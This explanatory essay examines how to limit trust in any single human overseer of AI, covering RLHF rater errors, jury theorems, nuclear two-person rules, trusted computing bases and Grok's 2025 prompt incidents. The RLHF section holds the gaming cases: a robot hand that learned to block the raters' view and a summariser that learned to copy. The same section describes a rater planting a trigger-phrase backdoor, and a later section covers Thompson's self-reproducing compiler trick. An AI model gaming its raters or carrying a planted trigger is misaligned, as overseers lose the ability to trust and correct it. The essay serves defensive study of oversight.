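# Limiting trust in any single human overseer of AI: redundancy, separation of duties and audits

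## What it means to trust a human overseer, and how more people help

Human oversight of AI is the work people do to keep a system's behaviour within acceptable limits. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using a system for a particular task, in which one or more people monitor the system and intervene when necessary. Much of the work happens before anyone uses the system. People write down what good behaviour is, judge samples of output, build a training process on those judgments, test the result and approve its release. An overseer is anyone whose judgment or approval the system's training, release or use depends on.

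Overseers get tired, misread instructions, share their colleagues' assumptions and occasionally lie. Gaube and colleagues note that overseers can miss faulty output and add errors and biases of their own. Trusting an overseer means that if that person fails in any of these ways, the system goes wrong and nothing else in the process stops it. The obvious remedy is to add people, such as a second signatory, a panel in place of one judge, or an inspector who checks the work afterwards. How much they help depends mostly on whether they fail at the same time as the person they are backing up.

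### The jobs, and what follows when one goes wrong

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, typically get part of their behaviour from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three steps. First, people give feedback on the language model's outputs. Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict that feedback. Finally, they train the language model further to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. People do five different jobs in this process.

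Someone first writes the guidelines, the instructions that tell raters what counts as a good output. A mistake here reaches every rater at once. In an early experiment on summarising text, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but did not tell them to penalise copying. The trained model turned into a copier: it lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters liked the results. They preferred them to summaries written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. A majority of three raters settled each of those comparisons, and a majority of thirty with the same instructions would presumably have settled them the same way. (The gap in the instructions may not be the whole story. The paper also suggests that raters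 found copied text quick to check, and so checked mainly for that.)

Raters then compare or score outputs, usually for pay, and their errors become training data. Casper and colleagues note that raters often earn a fixed sum per example, which gives them a reason to hurry, and that some tasks are too hard for even a careful rater to judge correctly. In one case they describe, people judged a simulated robotic hand from flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to place itself between the raters' viewpoint and the object because this looked the same to them as reaching for it.

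The next people to trust are the engineers who train the reward model. If they train it badly, the system pursues something that no rater asked for. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured how well superficial features of a text, such as verbosity, predict which of two answers is preferred. These features had a correlation of +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and −0.12 with people's choices. The models tended to prefer the features that the people they were trained to stand in for slightly disliked.

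Testers examine the system before release and are best placed to catch earlier mistakes. If they miss a defect, nobody learns of it until users find it. Their job is hard. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, even with unlimited time to check them. Testers who judge by the raters' guidelines will also tend to pass whatever the raters passed.

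Last, somebody approves the release. If they approve it without proper checks, earlier mistakes reach the public, including ones that testers found and reported. The approver can also lack real power. Gaube and colleagues warn that making a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it creates an illusion of human control.

### Random error, shared error and bad faith

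A rater who misreads a question or clicks the wrong button makes a random error, and such errors are common. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) call it "ubiquitous" for outside factors to flip the preference a rater meant to express. Different raters mostly make these errors on different items, so colleagues can outvote the rater who made the error.

Shared error is different, because many people are wrong on the same items, as with the copied summaries. In practice, it can be hard to separate from random error. Xu and colleagues let the chance of a flip vary from item to item, and an item that is easy for one rater to get wrong is probably easy for the next rater to get wrong too.

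An overseer can also act in bad faith, by knowingly giving a wrong answer or hiding a known failure. A dishonest rater can choose which cases to corrupt. For example, Casper and colleagues describe a rater who plants a hidden behaviour in the system by preferring harmful output whenever a certain trigger phrase appears. In 2023 they thought it unclear how feasible this was, although a similar attack on a related training method had needed very few examples.

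People use three safeguards wherever they have had to deal with these failures. Redundancy means giving the same task to more than one person, so that one failure does not decide the result. It is best suited to catching random error. Separation of duties means splitting a process so that nobody controls all the steps needed to cause or hide a failure. It mainly guards against bad faith, though it also stops some honest mistakes if the next person checks the work. Its strictest form is the two-person rule, under which an act needs two authorised people and either can stop it. An audit is a later check by someone who did not do the work. It can expose carelessness and dishonesty, and the prospect of one may discourage both. It can also expose shared error, but only if the auditor uses a different standard from the one that misled everyone else.

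Audits happen after the work they check. In the 2019 summarising experiment, raters worked while the model was training, so some of a poor rater's labels could already have gone into the reward model by the time quality checks identified the problem.

### Voting when errors are independent

The case for redundancy goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published the first jury theorem in 1785. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, state it for voters choosing between two options. If each voter has the same chance, above one half, of picking the correct option, and the voters are right or wrong independently of each other, the probability that the majority is correct rises towards certainty as the group grows.

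Suppose raters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. In a panel of three, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five raters, the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

The benefit of adding raters disappears quickly if one of them is dishonest. Suppose one member of the panel of three always votes for the wrong answer. The majority is then right only when both honest members are, which happens 64% of the time, while a single honest rater working alone is right 80% of the time. In a panel of five with one saboteur, the majority is right 81.9% of the time, barely more often than one honest rater.

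Independence is the premise that most often fails, and it can fail even among people who never speak to each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain that voters respond to common causes, such as the same misleading evidence or the same hot room. Suppose each rater's overall accuracy stays at 80%, but one item in ten misleads every rater. On the remaining items, each rater is independently right eight times in nine. A majority vote is then right 86.9% of the time with three raters and 89.0% with five, and no panel of any size can exceed 90%.

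The votes are plausibly independent if we consider each item separately, with its evidence and circumstances held fixed. But on an item with a trap, voters are no longer more likely to be right than wrong, so the theorem's other premise fails. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that larger groups can still do better than smaller ones, provided that voters face helpful circumstances more often than equally misleading ones, but that their reliability levels off below certainty.

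Influence between raters does similar damage. Suppose every rater copies a respected colleague with some fixed probability and otherwise judges alone. As the group grows, its majority vote still becomes almost certain to be right only if that probability is below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is a rater's own accuracy. For raters who are right 80% of the time, the threshold is 37.5%. Above it, the majority of a large group will almost surely be wrong whenever the colleague is wrong.

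### What averaging can remove

Many ratings are scores rather than votes, and for scores there is an exact account of what extra raters buy. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, use it to compare people with language models at estimating what share of a group would find an online comment toxic. For the average of n ratings,

mean squared error = bias² + ρV + (1 − ρ)V/n

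Bias is the distance between the truth and the average answer that raters of this kind would give. V is the variance of a single rater's answer, which measures how widely individual answers scatter around that average. The correlation ρ (rho) measures how strongly two raters' deviations from that average are related. It is 0 if the deviations are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

Averaging doesn't reduce bias, because if every rater scores two points too high, their mean is also two points too high. The other two terms come from the variance of the average, which is the sum of n terms for the raters' own variances, each V/n², and n(n − 1) terms for pairs of different raters, each ρV/n². The raters' own terms sum to V/n, which shrinks as n grows. The number of pairs grows about as fast as the n² it is divided by, so the pair terms' sum approaches ρV rather than zero. Collecting terms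 gives the formula above, in which only (1 − ρ)V/n shrinks as raters are added.

Here is an illustration with assumed values: V = 1, ρ = 0.2 and a bias of 0.5. The last column is explained below.

| Raters | Bias² | ρV | (1 − ρ)V/n | Mean squared error | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 3.6 |
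| 100 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 4.8 |

Adding nine raters removes more than half of the error, but adding ninety more removes almost nothing. In Amin and colleagues' human panels, which had at most ten members, the error also fell quickly over the first few people and then levelled off.

### The effective number of raters

It is convenient to turn ρ into a head count. Ask how many independent raters would give an average with the same variance as n correlated ones, and the answer is

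effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached the same general conclusion that any set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. At a correlation of ρ = 0.2, ten raters are worth about 3.6 independent ones. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation no number of raters is worth more than 5 independent ones.

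A correlation of 0.2 is not extreme. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured 0.21 among ten language models acting as judges, so the ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Kohli's nine AI judges, drawn from seven model families, were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent judges on three sets of language questions. On one set, when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges. Human labels were less redundant. Kohli estimates that ten are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, though this estimate is rough because it treats the annotators as interchangeable draws from a pool and does not follow particular people from item to item.

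The formula has no term for bias. If every rater makes the same mistake to the same degree, the effective number can be high while the panel is confidently wrong. Kohli's human figure has the same limitation, because the "correct" answer to each question was the majority view of a hundred annotators, so any mistake that most of them shared was counted as correct.

The effective number also does not measure how often a majority will be right, as Hossain and colleagues stress. In the example with the trap, the correlation between two raters' errors is 0.44, which caps the effective number at 2.25. Yet a large panel there is right 90% of the time, slightly more often than three independent raters. Hossain and colleagues also found that when errors concentrate in a subgroup of judges, the measured average correlation can fall while majority decisions get worse.

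A two-person rule fails when both people wrongly approve the same act. If each person wrongly approves an act with probability q, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both approve it is q² + ρq(1 − q). When q is 1 in 100, this probability is 1 in 10,000 if their errors are independent and about 1 in 480 if ρ is 0.2. If the second person signs whatever the first has signed, ρ is 1 and the probability is 1 in 100, the same as with one person.

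## The two-person rule and personnel screening for US nuclear weapons

The best-known two-person rule governs the launch of Minuteman missiles, the long-range nuclear missiles that the US Air Force keeps in underground silos. Two officers in a buried control centre operate a group of these missiles, and neither can launch one alone.

### A launch, step by step

A launch order includes an authorisation code, which the officers compare with a code inside a sealed envelope called a sealed authenticator. The envelope sits in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one of them. Both officers must agree that the order is valid.

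Each officer then puts a launch key into a slot on the control panel. The slots are too far apart for one person to reach both, and the officers must turn their keys at the same time. A crew in a second control centre must also verify the order and turn its keys. A launch therefore takes four people, four locks and four key turns.

The rule suits this job unusually well. Turning a key is a narrow act at a known moment, and the officers only have to decide whether two codes match, not whether a launch is wise. The code in the envelope comes from outside the crew, so neither officer can argue the other into accepting a false order. Air Force policy also requires both people to know the task and each to be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step by the other. Because each officer has a veto, one of them can stop a crew from carrying out a genuine order, but the launch can still go ahead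 because the squadron's five control centres are linked and any two of the other crews can launch its missiles.

Rowan (2015), in *A Perfect Record*, notes that despite close calls, there has never been an unauthorised launch of a nuclear weapon or an accidental detonation of a warhead. It is hard to say how much the two-person rule contributed to this, because other technical and procedural safeguards were also in place, and nobody knows how many officers would have tried to launch alone if they could have.

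### Choosing and watching the people

A two-key system offers little protection if both officers are unfit, so the Defense Department runs a Personnel Reliability Program for everyone who works with nuclear weapons. Before certifying a person, officials review a security investigation and medical and personnel records, and they interview the candidate. Supervisors and colleagues then keep watching for trouble at work or at home, such as heavy drinking or debt. Commanders can suspend someone from nuclear duties while they look into a concern and, if it proves serious, decertify the person temporarily or permanently.

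The department's directive states that losing certification is not a punishment. This is sensible, because people hide problems if the consequences of admitting them are too severe. In practice, decertification and punishment are harder to separate, since the same conduct that disqualifies someone can also bring disciplinary action.

Screening can fail at each stage. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, note that Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie-detector tests. Other people are honest when they are hired and change later. Leonid Smirnov worked at a Russian nuclear plant for many years before stealing 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from it in 1992.

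Continuing observation should catch such changes, but only if people report what they see. Bunn and Sagan describe Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who shot and killed thirteen people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. He had defended suicide bombing to colleagues and superiors for years. Removing an officer was slow and troublesome, the army was short of people with his speciality, and all his formal evaluations were positive. The army kept the detailed files that might have shown a pattern at each posting and destroyed them when he moved on.

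Even reliable people can be coerced, and coercion can defeat a two-person rule directly. In 2004 thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where the vault opened only if two managers worked together. The thieves held the managers' families hostage and made both men help. (Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with having been in on the plot, and a court acquitted him.)

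### Minot, 2007

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads under one wing, and nobody on board knew they were there. The Air Force was moving cruise missiles to Barksdale and was supposed to remove their warheads first. The bomber carried twelve of the missiles on two pylons, the racks that hang under the wings.

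According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), the trouble began when staff at Minot decided to send a different pylon in place of one of the two scheduled, because its missiles had parts closer to their expiry dates. They put the change into the movement plan but not into the documents that crews used for their daily work, which still listed the original pylon. Nobody had prepared that pylon for the flight, and its missiles still had their warheads.

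A cruise missile looks the same from the outside whatever it contains, so procedure required four groups in turn to check the payload: the breakout crew that opened the storage facility, the convoy crew that towed the missiles, the crew chief at the aircraft and the aircrew. At a February 2008 hearing, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), Senator Carl Levin went through a longer list of missed steps, and an Air Force general agreed that it was "pretty accurate". The table combines the two accounts.

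| Who | What they had to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout crew | Verify every missile in the facility before any other work began | Did not do so properly, while the convoy crew was already hooking up the trailer |
| Deputy maintenance chief | Report problems and have the payload verified | Noticed that the pylon's number was wrong, but did neither |
| Convoy crew | Verify the payload before towing | Did not check |
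| Munitions scheduling office | Verify the pylon's status before permitting the move | Gave permission without verifying |
| Crew chief | Verify the payload before accepting it | Did not check |
| Aircrew | Check every missile on both pylons | Inspected only one pylon |
| Aircraft commander | Confirm that the crew had checked each missile, and log it | Did neither |

*The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the aircrew inspected the pylon with the correct, inert missiles. The bomber then sat at Barksdale for nine hours before a crew came to unload it. That crew followed the procedure, looked at the missiles and found the warheads, about 36 hours after they had left storage. Until then, nobody had noticed they were gone. The extra guards that the Air Force posts around a nuclear-armed aircraft had been absent at Minot because nobody there knew they were needed.

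Four checks give less protection when the groups doing them share a reason to skip them. Suppose, for illustration, that each group skips its check one time in ten. If the groups skip independently, all four will do so once in 10,000 flights, but a shared reason makes this more likely. At Minot, everyone thought the missiles were inert, and a check for warheads seems pointless to people who are sure there are none. The Board accepted that this belief might explain the lapse but did not think it was the full explanation. When it interviewed other crews, it found that some did not think "verify" on their checklists required them to physically look at the missile.

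The safeguards had also weakened over the years. The first verification should take about 45 minutes, and crews had saved time by starting other work before it was finished. Inert pylons had once had placards on several sides and orange cones around them, but at Minot the only marking was a single sheet of paper. Crews had once physically checked the weapons' serial numbers and then signed for them at every handover. The Air Force had dropped this practice for bomber weapons but kept it for long-range missile warheads.

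Inspectors failed to notice these changes. The Board found that an inspection could involve preparing just one aircraft. General Larry Welch, who led the Board's study, told senators that the scope of inspections had become "too thin", according to *Nuclear Inspections Lacking* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

After the flight, the Air Force temporarily decertified 90 people and later restored those found not to have been involved. Its investigator estimated that about 25 people had failed in some duty. The Board recommended storing inert missiles separately from live ones and bringing back the signed handovers. Requiring a signature with a serial number makes a check harder to skip, because the person signing has to look at the weapon and is accountable for what they wrote.

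### Malmstrom, 2014

Missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana broke the rules together and on purpose, unlike the people at Minot, who were careless or mistaken. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom had cheated on their monthly proficiency tests. Some had texted answers to others, and some had known about it and kept quiet. Investigators suspected 34 officers at first and 92 by the end of the month, roughly half of the launch officers at the base.

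All of them had passed the screening. They also shared a motive, because officers believed they needed perfect scores to be promoted, even though the pass mark was 90%. Such an incentive affects everyone at once, much as a misleading question affects every rater. It also weakens continuing observation, because the colleagues who should have reported the cheating were either taking part or protecting friends. The Air Force discovered the cheating almost by chance, when investigators looking into illegal drugs came across the messages.

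The cheating shows that certification and a shared code of conduct cannot guarantee that one officer will report another. Launching a missile is far more serious than cheating on a written test, so the case is not evidence that these officers would have helped each other launch one. Withholding something that the whole group needs is a safer guard against collusion. American missile submarines keep some of the launch keys in safes whose combinations nobody on board knows until a launch order provides them.

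### Can extra guards make a site less safe?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned about failures like Minot's three years before that incident. Officials had hurried to put more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001, and Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could backfire.

One of Sagan's reasons is that a new guard may cause the disaster. In 1984, after death threats against Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, officials added security staff at her residence to stop an attack from outside. That October, two of her guards assassinated her, and one of them was newly added. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a traitor (an assumed figure), a force of twenty has about a 2% chance of including at least one. Sagan also expected guards to shirk when they could rely on others, and managers to become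 overconfident and take more risks.

He later applied the argument to Minot in *On the Brink*, a book review for The American Scholar, where he wrote that nobody double-checked the missiles because everyone assumed someone else would. This is plausible, but the confusion over "verify" and the false belief about the missiles might have produced the same result even if nobody had shirked.

The best reply came from Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agreed that guards affect each other's performance and added other worries, including tired guards on longer shifts and rushed background checks. But he pointed out that no public data showed how strong these effects are, and that the conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions.

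In Sagan's numerical illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead had each new guard reduce the others' effectiveness by a fixed proportion. If n guards each have effectiveness e and succeed or fail independently, and one success is enough, the force's effectiveness is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. With three guards in Sagan's version, e is 45%, so the force is 83% effective (1 − 0.55³). The table gives the results for forces of up to six guards.

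| Guards | Each new guard subtracts 15 points | Each new guard cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each new guard cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In the first version, a third guard does slight harm and a sixth makes the force useless. In the last, extra guards keep helping until there is almost nothing left to gain. Bunn thought a proportional loss more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and the people who run them evidently don't expect a sixth guard to make the force useless. This is fairly weak evidence, as those people could be wrong. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a generic security system using Sagan's hypotheses and found support for two of the three mechanisms. But a simulation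 can't establish how strong the mechanisms are at a real site. Bunn proposed measuring their strength in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage, and having people from outside the guard force design the exercises.

Bunn also noted that a larger force has enough people to apply a two-person rule. I think this is central to the disagreement, because the effect of adding a guard depends on what power that guard receives. If each new guard can enter the vault alone, every addition creates another possible thief, but a lone thief can't get in if opening the vault takes two guards together. Sagan's warning about traitors therefore applies mainly when guards can enter alone. Under a two-person rule, adding people can make a site safer even if a few of them are dishonest, though his warning about shirking applies either way. In their later guide to insider threats, Bunn and Sagan advise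 managers not to assume that more guards automatically mean more security.

### Major Hering's question

The launch procedure includes checks on everyone except the president, who gives the order. In late 1973, when Richard Nixon was president, Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a Minuteman crewman, asked how he could be sure that a launch order "came from a sane president".

He got no answer that satisfied him. The Air Force took him off the course and moved to discharge him. When he appealed, it argued that a launch officer didn't need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, because he was a human being and had sworn an oath. A board of inquiry ruled against him, and he left the Air Force in 1975. A senior general later claimed that Hering had hedged about whether he would turn his key. Hering denied this, saying he had always been committed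 to following orders.

The Air Force had a reason for its position, since the president could not count on an order being carried out if every crew judged it for itself, and an enemy might then doubt the threat of retaliation. But the answer to Hering's question is that the president alone can authorise a launch, and no one else has to agree. The authenticator can establish that an order is genuine, but not that it is sane, and the two-person rule applies only to people below the president.

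### Staff who can change or copy an AI model

An engineer with enough access at an AI company might quickly copy a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model, or alter a system that millions of people use. The two-person rule for nuclear weapons carries over fairly well to these acts. Taking weights out of secure storage is a specific act, so a second employee can compare it with a request that someone else has approved and refuse if the two don't match. Two-person approval of software changes works in a similar way.

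It also makes sense to screen the people who have this access and monitor how they use it, though this is harder for a company than for the Air Force. An employer usually has less authority to look into its employees' debts, health and home lives, so it must rely more on limiting access and recording what people do with it. Theft is also harder to notice, because copying weights leaves the originals in place, whereas a stolen warhead is missing from storage. Since the company can't delete the thief's copy, approval beforehand matters more than an audit afterwards.

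Two-person control is less suited to most of the work that AI overseers do. Someone who writes guidelines for raters or decides that a model is safe to release has nothing like a launch crew's sealed codes to check the decision against, so a second person can only offer another judgement. Screening doesn't help much either, because the most likely failure in these jobs is an honest mistake. The people who told raters in 2019 to penalise inaccuracy but forgot to mention copying would presumably have passed any background check, and their colleagues could have watched them for years without seeing anything to report, because the mistake was in the instructions.

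## The trusted computing base, and the changes one employee made to Grok

For decades, computer scientists have asked which parts of a computer system could break its security by failing. They call those parts the trusted computing base and try to make it as small as possible. A company that runs an AI system can do the same, but its trusted base includes people as well as machines.

As with overseers, "trusted" describes dependence here, not merit. Other things being equal, a company is safer if it has to trust fewer people.

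### The gatekeeper

In the 1960s, computers became powerful enough for many people to use one machine at once. This was awkward for military users, because someone cleared to read secret files might share a machine with someone who had no clearance. An early solution, described in Weissman's *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System*, was to isolate the security mechanism from the rest of the system so that people could scrutinise it. Weissman counted personnel as part of the security problem but concentrated on the software.

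Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, gave the idea its standard form. The report describes a reference monitor, a gatekeeper between programs and data. Whenever a program tries to open a file, the monitor checks whether the program's user has permission. The mechanism that does this must meet three conditions:

- nobody can tamper with it
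- the system invokes it on every access, without exception
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely

An attacker can escape the gatekeeper's rules by rewriting it or by finding a way round it. The size limit is there because the usual alternative, repeatedly attacking a system and repairing whatever flaws turn up, can go on for years without showing that no flaws remain.

The US Defense Department built a rating scheme for computer systems on these ideas and published it in 1983. Known as the Orange Book after its cover, it defines the trusted computing base as all the protection mechanisms in a system, including hardware and software, that together enforce a security policy. To reach the upper ratings, designers had to keep code that wasn't needed for security out of the base. Under this definition, the base can enforce the policy only if administrators enter the right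 settings, such as each user's clearance, so even a flawless base will admit a spy whom a clerk has recorded as cleared.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One is to keep the design small and simple. Another, called separation of privilege, is to prefer a lock that needs two keys. Different people can then hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and the two-person rule for firing nuclear weapons.

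Simplicity shrinks the trusted base by removing parts. Separation of privilege shrinks it even though it adds a person to the process, because neither person can now do harm alone and only the pair together remains in the base.

### What a small kernel makes possible

The best example of the value of keeping trusted code small is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls the hardware and keeps programs apart, so a flaw in it can expose everything on the machine. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a mathematical proof that seL4's code does what its specification requires. The proof covers every possible input, which testing cannot do.

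The proof was feasible because seL4 has only about 9,000 lines of code. Even so, it ran to roughly 200,000 lines and took around 20 person-years, including building tools. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines. If proof effort grew only in proportion to length, a comparable proof for 30 million lines would take more than 60,000 person-years. Reusing some of the seL4 tools would reduce that total, but it would still be far too large to be practical.

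The trusted base still included the hardware and the compiler, which translates source code into the binary code a machine runs, because the proof assumed that both worked correctly. Later work removed the compiler from the base for some versions by checking its output against the source. The specification also stayed in the base, because if it allowed something nobody wanted, the proven kernel would allow it too.

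### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed why the compiler matters in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He altered a compiler so that whenever it translated Unix's login program, the resulting program would accept a secret password of his. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have spotted this, so he added a second trick that inserted both tricks whenever the compiler translated its own source code. He then deleted both from the source. Since programmers normally use a compiler to build its own next version, each new binary copy still contained the tricks, although they no longer appeared in the source code.

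Code review can't catch this attack, because the machine runs malicious code that doesn't appear in the source the reviewers read. Adding reviewers doesn't help, since they all read the same source.

David A. Wheeler proposed a test called diverse double-compiling in 2005 and developed it in his 2009 doctoral thesis. Testing a suspect compiler (A) this way requires a second compiler (T) with a separate origin.

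1. Use T to translate A's source code. This produces a compiler that should behave as A's source code prescribes, although its binary code looks different from A's because T produced it.
2. Use this new compiler to translate A's source code again.
3. Compare the result with A's binary, bit for bit.

If A was built from that source code and does only what the code specifies, the two should be identical, because compilers with the same behaviour translated the same text in both cases. A difference means that A doesn't match its source, or that something else about the build varied, such as a date stamp.

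T can be slow, and it can even be corrupt, as long as the corruption doesn't affect this test. An attacker would have to plant matching tricks in two compilers from different origins, so the correlation between their failures, as in the earlier arithmetic on panels, is probably close to zero. A match shows only that the binary comes from the source. People who read the source are therefore checking the right code, but it may still contain a mistake or a trick that they have missed.

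### Grok, February to July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, also replies to posts on the social network X. Like other chatbots, it works from a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company puts before every conversation. Someone can change Grok's replies for everyone by editing a few sentences of the prompt, without retraining the model.

In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change, believing it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI reversed the change once people pointed it out.

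Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. He also said the system was working as it should, since xAI left its prompts open to users. That openness did let users find the change, but only after it had gone live. And a company has a large trusted base if its product is safe only once every new employee has absorbed its culture.

The second change came at about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated subjects. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI blamed an unauthorised modification that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and admitted that "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". xAI did not name the person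 responsible or explain how they got round the review. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, the company later blamed the same modification for a reply in which Grok doubted that six million Jews died in the Holocaust.

By May, then, xAI had a gatekeeper, but it failed Anderson's second condition because someone could bypass it. xAI promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The last two measures are ways to detect a bad change after someone has made it.

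The July incident had a different cause. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated what it called an "upstream code path" for the version of Grok on X. The next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In an explanation quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said the update had pulled in old instructions that were no longer supposed to be in use. They included a line describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and directions to match the tone of the post it was answering and keep the reply engaging. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

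Willison (2025), a software developer who follows AI closely, found that the line about offending people, which xAI blamed, had never appeared in the prompts the company had published since May. xAI updated the public copy by hand, and Willison urged the company to automate publication.

### Had anyone reviewed the July update?

On 21 July, a bipartisan group of lawmakers asked xAI what checks it had added after May and whether it had followed its usual testing process for the update that Musk announced on 4 July (Rosen, Lankford and colleagues, 2025, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*).

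xAI gave its fullest account in August, in a reply to a different group of lawmakers. Jewish Insider obtained the letter, in which Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" and blamed an "unintended update". She wrote that it deviated sharply from the company's rigorous processes, and that xAI carries out extensive evaluations before any update. One can read this as an admission that somebody skipped the process. It is equally consistent with an update that a colleague approved without realising that it would revive old instructions. Neither the July apology nor the passages of the letter that Jewish Insider reported settle which of these happened.

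A reviewer might not have caught the problem. They might have seen only a few lines of code that fetched text from elsewhere, and even with the text, they would have needed to predict its effect. xAI already had the offensive replies and still had to run repeated experiments, removing parts of the instructions, to find which lines were responsible. A reviewer who read an instruction to reply "just like a human" would have been unlikely to foresee that Grok would praise Hitler. Testing the assembled system on real posts before release would have had a better chance of catching the problem, and Lim said that xAI had since added tests of this kind.

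The prompt was also only part of the cause. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking as saying that a tweak to the system prompt could not push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. If Bicking is right, part of the weakness was in the model, where someone reviewing the prompt would not see it.

Meanwhile, xAI was deliberately and openly editing Grok's politics. Over the 4 July weekend it added a public instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X*). Willison at first suspected that this line had caused the outburst, and xAI's later account does not rule out that it contributed. The New York Times reran Grok with its old prompts on 41 political questions and found that xAI's edits had changed its answers. In one example, reported in The Decoder's *New York Times says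 xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the version from 16 May declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In June Musk publicly accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" on this subject and promised to fix it, and by 6 July Grok was answering the question.

These edits appear to have been company policy, so a second signature would not have stopped them. Musk is in roughly the same position as the president in the nuclear launch procedure, because the people who check changes work for him. After the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI, a group of House Democrats asked whether Musk could alter the government's version of Grok on his own.

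### Two-party control in AI companies

A rule that employees must ask a colleague before making a change works only if they follow it, so software companies make machines enforce it, typically in several steps. An engineer proposes a change, and the server that stores the company's code blocks the merge until a second engineer approves. A separate build server turns the approved code into a runnable program and attaches a digital signature, a number computed from the program and a secret key. The machines that serve users run only programs with a valid signature.

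The approval has to apply to one exact version of the text, or the author could get a harmless version approved and edit it afterwards. Later in the process, the signature protects the program from such edits, because changing a single character makes the signature invalid.

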